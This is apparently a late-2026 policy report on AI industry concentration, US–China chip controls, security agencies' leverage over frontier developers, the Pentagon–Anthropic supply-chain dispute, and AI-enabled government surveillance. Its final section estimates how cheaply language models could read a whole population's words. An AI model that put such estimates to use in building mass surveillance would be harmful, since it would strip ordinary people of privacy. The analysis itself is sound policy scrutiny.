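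Neither case proves much about frontier AI. IBM was reporting on its own programme, and the British regulator chose which start-ups to admit and probably chose promising ones. Another study the paper cites found that joining the scheme raised funding by about 15 percent, a far smaller effect.

China offers a closer comparison, because it has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023 and its developers have still stayed close to the frontier. A badly timed rule can cause a company to fall behind its competitors. A mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months, which is longer than the present gap between open-weight and closed models. But most leading models passed within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to provide, and Chinese regulators had approved 346 services by March 2025.

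How much a restraint slows AI development also depends on the kind of restraint. A safety test may delay one model, while an order to let rivals use a company's cloud on fair terms may speed up several others. General paperwork tends to burden small companies most. After the American banking reform of 2010, 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. Easing such rules would help small AI developers more than large ones.

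Companies often cite national rivalry to oppose rules that apply only to the most powerful models. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test such models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The bill would have cost small developers little directly, since few could afford to train a model large enough to be covered.

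### How security became an economic argument

The AI Now Institute argues that American companies gained a great deal when politicians began to treat economic success and national security as one goal. Companies could ask for public support, describe regulation as a threat to the nation, and present themselves as too strategically important to fail.

AI Now divides the history of this argument into two periods. From the mid-2010s, companies mainly used the race to resist new laws, including a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on accountability for AI. In the mid-2020s, the government began to help them actively through investment, subsidies and export controls. The Biden administration attached a few conditions to this help, such as the use of renewable energy, but the Trump administration dropped them.

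The companies moved closer to the security agencies during the same years. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses of its models in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google ended its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. The security argument has also worked against some companies. Export controls closed a large market to Nvidia, and a government that considers AI vital to security also wants a say in which models developers release.

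AI Now shows convincingly who benefits from the race argument and how often they use it. The argument's effect on the outcome is harder to show, because the bills AI Now lists had other opponents and Congress passes few technology laws of any kind. The argument may also be true even when the companies making it benefit from it. Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If so, the argument would help good proposals as well as bad ones.

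### What governments have done

Governments have justified all the measures in the table at least partly by competition with other countries.

| Measure | Date | Size | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grants for chip factories | August 2022 | $39 billion | Large chipmakers, including foreign ones |
| US controls on chip exports to China | From October 2022 | – | American developers of every size |
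| European AI "gigafactories" | 2025 | €20 billion | European developers, and Nvidia |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Passed by the House in May 2025, never enacted | – | All developers, and the largest in particular |
| Faster US permits and federal land | July 2025 | Data centres above 100 megawatts | Large companies |
| US government stake in Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion for about 10 percent | One large but struggling chipmaker |
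| US rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | – | American cloud companies abroad |

Help with permits most clearly favours large companies. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to speed up approvals for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer federal land for them. A start-up that needs five megawatts gets no direct help, though it may benefit later if the new sites make compute cheaper to rent.

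The grants and the Intel stake had a different purpose. Much of the grant money went to TSMC and Samsung because the government wanted factories in the United States, regardless of who owned them. Intel had fallen far behind TSMC, so keeping it in business could reduce concentration among foundries. Frontier developers received none of this money, though they would benefit from a second supplier.

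European governments want to depend less on American companies. The European Commission's planned gigafactories would each hold about 100,000 AI chips. In February 2025, President Macron announced investment pledges of around €110 billion for AI in France. These plans could help European developers that cannot afford their own data centres. But Nvidia stands to sell many of the chips, and AI Now points out that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI".

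The proposed ban on state AI laws would have spared every developer the cost of following different rules in different states. The largest developers had the most to gain, because bills like SB 1047 were aimed at them. After Congress dropped the ban, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Export controls and remote access

The chip controls come closest to a direct attempt to win the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to 2021 and 2022, when officials decided to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down. The controls help American developers against Chinese ones but hurt American chip sellers. Nvidia said new restrictions would cost it $8 billion of sales in one quarter of 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the Trump administration later annoyed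 security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market.

Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the end of 2025, even the smallest of the five main American developers used about 800 times that much compute.

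The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to apply for a licence, while Microsoft could equip a data centre in the same city without one. Any qualifying American company can use the exemption, but the hyperscalers are best placed to build abroad on a large scale. However, the limit on serving Chinese customers also restricts them.

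The rule shows how far security officials now shape the AI market. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

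Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect will not appear before February 2027. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

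*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is more sceptical of chip controls. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had reduced innovation, and it notes that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. But the study covered companies that make chips, not developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek that have to obtain them. More efficient methods help developers who are short of chips, but would help them more if they had a larger supply.

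### Would the industry have concentrated anyway?

Commercial competition could by itself explain most of the concentration within the United States. High fixed costs would limit the number of developers even without rivalry with China, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had two-thirds of the world's cloud market by early 2024. Public money has played a small part. The government's stake in Intel cost little more than 1 percent of what four hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026, and Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project announced in January 2025, is a private venture.

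Evidence from other countries also suggests that national rivalry is not enough to create a national champion. European governments worry about falling behind and spend public money on AI, but none of the five developers with the most compute is European. In China, where the state is more deeply involved, several developers still compete for the lead.

Rivalry has a clearer effect on concentration worldwide, because export controls keep chips from Chinese companies. Suppose these companies would have owned 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 without the controls, instead of just over 5 percent, and every other owner's share would have shrunk in proportion. The five American hyperscalers would then have held about 64 percent instead of 71.

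Within the United States, rivalry probably matters more for the laws and antitrust cases it discourages the government from pursuing. That effect is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the rivalry. The race argument has not stopped all antitrust enforcement, as Google's defeat in the search monopoly case shows.

A financial crash would better test whether national rivalry leads governments to favour large firms. If OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer pay for its compute, officials who believed in national champions would have a reason to rescue it with public money, or to let a larger American company buy it despite the harm to competition. Rivalry with China would then influence who controlled one of the world's leading AI developers.

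## What security agencies control and what they depend on

American security agencies can influence what AI developers do in four ways, and in 2026 they used all of them. They can buy models, examine some of them before public release, delay or stop a release, and punish a company that refuses their terms. But as far as outsiders know, no agency builds frontier models itself, so the agencies depend on the companies they are trying to direct.

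### What the agencies buy

Security agencies have power over suppliers that depend on their contracts. The table lists the main publicly known American defence and intelligence contracts. The amounts are ceilings, so actual spending may be far lower.

| Buyer | Supplier | Date | Ceiling | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | December 2022 | $9 billion, shared | Cloud computing, including secret networks |
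| National Security Agency | Amazon | 2022 | $10 billion | Cloud computing |
| Pentagon | Palantir | Raised in May 2025 | About $1.3 billion | The Maven system |
| Pentagon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | June and July 2025 | $200 million each | Trial uses of frontier models |
| US Army | Palantir | August 2025 | $10 billion | Software and data services |

Palantir sells software that brings scattered data together for analysis. Its Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets.

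The frontier developers' contracts are small next to those of the cloud companies and Palantir. Anthropic's runs for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it is worth at most $25 million a quarter. That was less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when it won the contract and about 0.15 percent a year later, so cancelling the contract would do the company little financial harm.

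Government work also brings developers advantages beyond payment. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, and a newcomer would probably wait about as long. Defence contractors have built Claude into their products, so a developer that loses the Pentagon's approval may lose these contractors as customers too.

The Pentagon's bargaining power comes mainly from competition between developers. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns about military uses. Three days later the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. A developer that refuses a use can therefore lose the business without preventing the use if a rival with a similar model accepts.

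### Seeing a model first

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets agencies examine some models before they go on sale. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has the central role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

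1. The NSA and other agencies develop secret tests of how well a model can hack into computers.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

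The order calls this a voluntary framework and does not authorise any compulsory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the final order still creates a lasting system for reviewing models before release.

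The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies had agreed or whether the NSA had already received an unreleased model.

How much power the NSA gains from access to a model depends on the kind of access. If the NSA uses the model through the company's own service, the company can end that access. If the NSA runs a copy on government computers, it can keep using that copy after a dispute, but it will need the company for the next version. If the NSA has access only for security testing, it can learn what the model can do but can't use it for daily work.

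There is a good security case for letting the NSA see models early. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever has it first. If a hospital's security team has it first, the team can repair the hospital's computers before criminals attack them. The executive order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share information about flaws and coordinate repairs. Defense One (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools.

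Some secrecy is also reasonable. Attackers could use a public test of hacking ability to learn which skills to train into their own models, and they could use a public list of a model's successes to find systems that nobody has repaired yet.

Developments in encryption during the second half of 2026 strengthened this case. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The NSA then warned the public and issued guidance on switching to stronger methods. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skills to handle such a crisis.

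A 30-day preview gives defenders a useful but limited advantage. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by about four to seven months, so attackers who need a model they can run without the developer's safeguards already wait that long. An extra month lengthens the defenders' head start by a seventh to a quarter. The head start ends when open-weight models catch up, and the White House told developers in August that the framework would not cover those models.

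The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and it can no longer exploit a flaw once it reports it for repair. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disabled hospital computers in Britain with a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA, which had known about the underlying flaw for years. An agency with early access to every frontier model would have to choose between reporting flaws and exploiting them far more often. According to Defense One, the NSA already uses Anthropic's Mythos model to test American military defences and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

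The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered model and judge which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The government has also not published criteria for trusted partners, so a company it leaves out cannot tell why.

### Deciding when a model comes out

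On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models at the time, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The models returned after the department gave permission on 1 July, as *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported.

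Export controls can apply to a model that never leaves an American data centre. The government can require a licence before a company provides controlled technology to people abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. A developer that sells its model over the internet has customers in many countries and may employ foreign researchers. If it cannot quickly separate foreign users from everyone else, a licence requirement can in effect force it to switch the model off for all of them.

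The two models were unavailable for nineteen days. That is a short delay for most products, but it showed other developers that the government could stop a release without a new law.

OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, then released it to the public in July. The government issued no formal order that could be challenged in court, and people outside the discussions could not tell how much pressure it had applied.

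The government's influence soon extended to choosing customers. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July the American broadcaster CNBC cited two people who said both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this report with the White House's position that participation is voluntary.

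Even if the White House is right about the law, the companies may still feel unable to refuse. The same government buys their models, can restrict their exports and can try to exclude them from defence work, as it did with Anthropic in March. Conner calls this a de facto licensing system. In one way it gives officials more freedom than a formal system would, because a licensing law normally includes published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

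Much about the framework remains secret. As of October the administration had not published it, and Conner could not determine which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release details. Earlier, in June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been told to stop publishing its findings.

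The NSA may control some research as well as model releases. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked companies to pause their research on breaking encryption, partly because it feared China would steal the work. It is unclear whether all of them paused. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported the agency's denial that it was slowing AI down. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

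A pause in such research may well be sensible. VandeHei, who says the arrangement is "like a secret regulatory regime", also thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. But outsiders can judge this case only because someone talked to a journalist, and they know almost nothing about the models the administration rejected.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The dispute over Claude began as a contract negotiation. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had agreed to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

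Anthropic removed most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

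The Pentagon mainly objected that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Officials said that Anthropic had suggested they call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. They also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told them before the designation that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be certain that an essential tool will be available when they need it.

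On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential for defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

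The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Lawfare, two laws allow the government to designate a supplier this way, and it had publicly used them only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Wong (2026), in *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation*, quotes Anthropic as saying the label was "historically reserved for US adversaries".

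Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, but each law sends such challenges to a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Trump's and Hegseth's bans, and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
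| Main ruling | Found the measures unlawful on 27 August | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September |
| Effect | Agencies may not enforce the wider bans | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had first argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It dropped that argument because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and then argued that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. But officials had threatened to declare the company essential to defence only days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, a senior official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

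Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to the wider punishment, which Anthropic estimated would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so most of the pressure came from the threat to its other customers.

The appeals court gave military judgement more weight. In April, it let the designation stand while it considered the case, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September ruling, in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support"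 for treating Claude as a security risk.

The two courts drew different conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands how AI models work. At a hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind, so she concluded that this lack of understanding could not justify singling out Anthropic. If unpredictability alone is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier developer whose terms it disliked.

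Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, presumably because she thought Anthropic did not meet it. The procurement law in the California case defines the term as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly refuses to sell for certain purposes does not obviously fit that definition.

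On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

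### When an agency loses a model

The measures against Anthropic also showed how much the government relied on it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he issued his ultimatum. His directive then required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, because the military could not replace Claude immediately.

Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran on Claude when the US-Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

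According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His uncertainty fits the California court's finding that Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude and can't technically enforce its restrictions. Although the military depended on Anthropic for a good model, the company had to trust the military to respect the contract.

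Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June, which showed the agency's dependence. Defense One attributes the loss to the export-control dispute, although a Nextgov headline at the time linked it to the supply-chain dispute. In either case, one part of the government acted against a company, and another part lost a tool as a result.

A national security directive issued the same month told agencies to buy from a range of suppliers so that they would not depend on one company. This is harder when one developer is ahead. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from the public, and officials wanted it despite the dispute. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. Other developers have since released models with similar abilities, so Anthropic has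 probably lost some of its leverage.

### How China compares

The Chinese state has the same four levers, with fewer legal limits on their use. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Other laws require companies to give technical help and data to the police and state security ministries. Chinese officials deny that these duties require companies to spy abroad. But a Chinese developer that disagreed with an agency could not realistically win against it in court, as Anthropic did in California.

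The Communist Party also has influence inside companies. Its rules call for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members. In some companies the organisation does little beyond meetings and training, while in others managers consult it on important decisions. The state can also buy a small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

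China's military procurement is less centralised than these powers suggest. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were among the biggest winners, but most of the organisations with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. As in the United States, the military needs technology that its traditional suppliers do not make.

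Procurement records can exaggerate how closely a developer works with the military. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. But DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so another company could download one and sell a military product based on it without DeepSeek's help. Security agencies can use an open-weight model freely, and its developer cannot impose limits like Anthropic's.

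China requires public AI services to pass checks that cover political content as well as security, which makes its system far more intrusive for users than the American one. But companies know the requirement exists, and regulators publish lists of registered services. American developers face a narrower review, but the public has not seen its rules.

Chinese companies still have some room to follow their own plans. For example, some developers pursue AGI even though the government has not set it as a goal. Many companies also prefer Nvidia's chips to the Chinese ones that officials promote. The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved the company from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell it to Meta. Beijing responded by opening a review of the sale, so it still had some power over the company after the move.

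The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in 2021 despite regulators' concerns about its data. Within days, the regulators ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. Other companies can learn from this what officials will tolerate, so the state rarely has to repeat the punishment. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could have a similar effect on American developers, especially if the appeals court's ruling stands.

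### Who controls whom

Open disagreements best show whether the state or the company has control. The state clearly had control in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. In China the state would probably win almost any direct conflict, although companies can avoid many conflicts by acting before officials have decided what they want.

Neither side controlled the other in the dispute over Claude's military use. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, while the Pentagon lost a model it valued but remained free to pursue any lawful use. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A refusal to sell would be a veto only if no other developer could supply a similar model, and OpenAI was ready to supply one.

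There is much less evidence of companies controlling the state. Their clearest successes are in shaping rules, which they can do without defeating an agency directly. If Sacks's objections weakened the May draft of the executive order, developers gained from having someone sympathetic close to the president. A company could gain control over operations if its models pulled far ahead of others, because agencies would then have no comparable alternative. Anthropic had a little of that power when it alone had Mythos.

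In the third arrangement, the agencies and the companies share power at the expense of everyone else, as with the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. The developer gets a good relationship with the government and attracts customers who value early access, while the agencies get the model first and a say in who else may use it. Banks on the list can repair their systems before other banks can. Smaller developers, foreign governments and most of the public have no part in deciding who gets access.

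This arrangement can weaken checks more than an open quarrel does. When Anthropic sued, the Pentagon had to explain its decision to judges, and the public learned about the emails, the ultimatum and the changing reasons. But neither side has a reason to go to court if a developer agrees to delay a model at the NSA's request, and an excluded company may not know there was a decision to challenge. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House and companies have also worked out safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers have criticised the government's approach as "ad-hoc".

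The known cases of cooperation mostly concern hacking and encryption, where some secrecy protects the public. They don't show that the agencies have used early access to favour a company or silence a critic. But officials used a security power against Anthropic in a dispute that, according to one court, was really about criticism of the government. The same officials now help decide when frontier models come out and who gets them first.

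## AI and government use of personal data

Governments have long collected more personal data than their staff could read. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. No agency could employ enough people to listen to all of a country's calls, so most callers had some privacy. AI is removing this limit on analysis, which one expert quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) says has replaced collection as the limit on surveillance.

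### What it costs to read everyone's words

A person who speaks and writes 10,000 words a day would produce 3.65 million words a year, or about 4.7 million tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could process a year of that person's words for about 50 cents, and a year of words from 330 million Americans for roughly $160 million.

Prices for AI models vary widely at the end of 2026. Google charges $0.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and will double the price in January. CloudPrice's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite* lists a smaller Google model from $0.15, and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists an open-weight Chinese model from $0.018.

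| Model | Price per million tokens read | One person for a year | 330 million people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cheapest supplier | $0.018 | 9 cents | $28 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | $0.15 | 71 cents | $235 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, December 2026 | $0.75 | $3.56 | $1.2 billion |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | $1.50 | $7.12 | $2.3 billion |

The highest total is a little over 2 percent of the roughly $100 billion the United States spends on intelligence each year. Having Gemini 3.8 Flash write a 100-word note on each person every day would add about $59 million at the December price.

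Human readers would cost far more. At 250 words a minute, one person's daily words take 40 minutes to read, so reading everyone's would take 27.5 million people working eight hours a day, every day. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 189,000 informers in 1989, for a population of about 16 million. At the same ratio of employees to population, a US secret police would employ 1.8 million people. But Stasi officers also recruited informers, searched homes and interrogated people, which a language model cannot do.

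The calculation leaves out the hardest part, obtaining the words. People say most of their 10,000 words aloud, and no agency records every conversation in America. Storing the text would cost only about $2 million a year, but video takes far more space and computing. The country had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018, according to a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*.

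Investigating false alarms would also take a lot of work. Suppose one American in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a model catches 99 percent of these 3,300 people but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 330,000 innocent people, so only one flag in a hundred would be correct. If each flag took an investigator a week to check, checking them all would take about 6,700 investigators a year, roughly half the number of special agents at the FBI. A government that only wants to frighten its critics can tolerate many more mistakes.

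At these prices, an agency does not need a frontier developer's help. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, but an agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's permission. Its power to watch people therefore depends more on its access to data than on its access to models.

### What companies collect and sell

Companies are the first to collect most of the data. The United States has no general federal privacy law, although separate laws cover health records, credit reports and children's data, and about twenty states have broader rules. The Federal Trade Commission can also punish companies that deceive their customers. Otherwise, companies can keep most of the data that users agree to hand over, usually by accepting terms that few people read.

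A company can give the government only the data it has. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October, it could provide only the account's creation time and last connection date, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Most AI assistants process conversations on their companies' servers, so those companies can hand over whatever they have stored.

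Agencies can also buy data from brokers, companies that gather and resell personal information. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026 it extended this protection to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. But agencies argue that these rulings cover only data that the government compels a company to produce, and so they can buy location records without a warrant.

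Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes several government purchases of personal data. In 2020, the press reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history.

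Older software could combine personal records if they shared a name or telephone number. A language model can also recognise someone from what they write and how they write it. Researchers have used models to match anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. An analyst without a suspect could also ask a model which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest.

Congress has considered closing this gap but has not done so. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would also limit purchases, is still pending. One of its sponsors, Senator Ron Wyden, argues that AI and the trade in consumer data have outpaced privacy law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government spy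 powers will expire if Congress doesn’t act. What to know*.

Intelligence agencies' own rules require them to assess and approve purchases of sensitive data and to protect that data, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. Just Security objects that each agency decides for itself what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' data. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first report on these purchases, with statistics on sensitive data. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make federal police agencies disclose their purchases too.

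### Section 702

The government can also compel companies to hand over data. In criminal cases, police generally need a warrant for the contents of messages, but only a subpoena for basic account details. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set looser rules for intelligence agencies, letting them obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, a special court approved the agencies' general procedures each year.

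Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they run out, and the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that those orders last until 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

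The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. Americans' messages to these targets go into the same database, and the NSA refuses to estimate how many Americans are affected. The FBI can search the database for an American by name or email address without a warrant. The FBI's past violations, which the court called "persistent and widespread", included searches for people arrested at protests. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, although ODNI (2026) describes that increase as slight.

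Congress is divided over whether these searches should need a warrant. An amendment to require one failed in a 212–212 tie in 2024, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. Courts are also divided, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports. A federal judge in New York supported a warrant requirement in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected one. In November 2026, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, but by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Even if Congress required a warrant for Americans, agencies could still search for foreigners without one.

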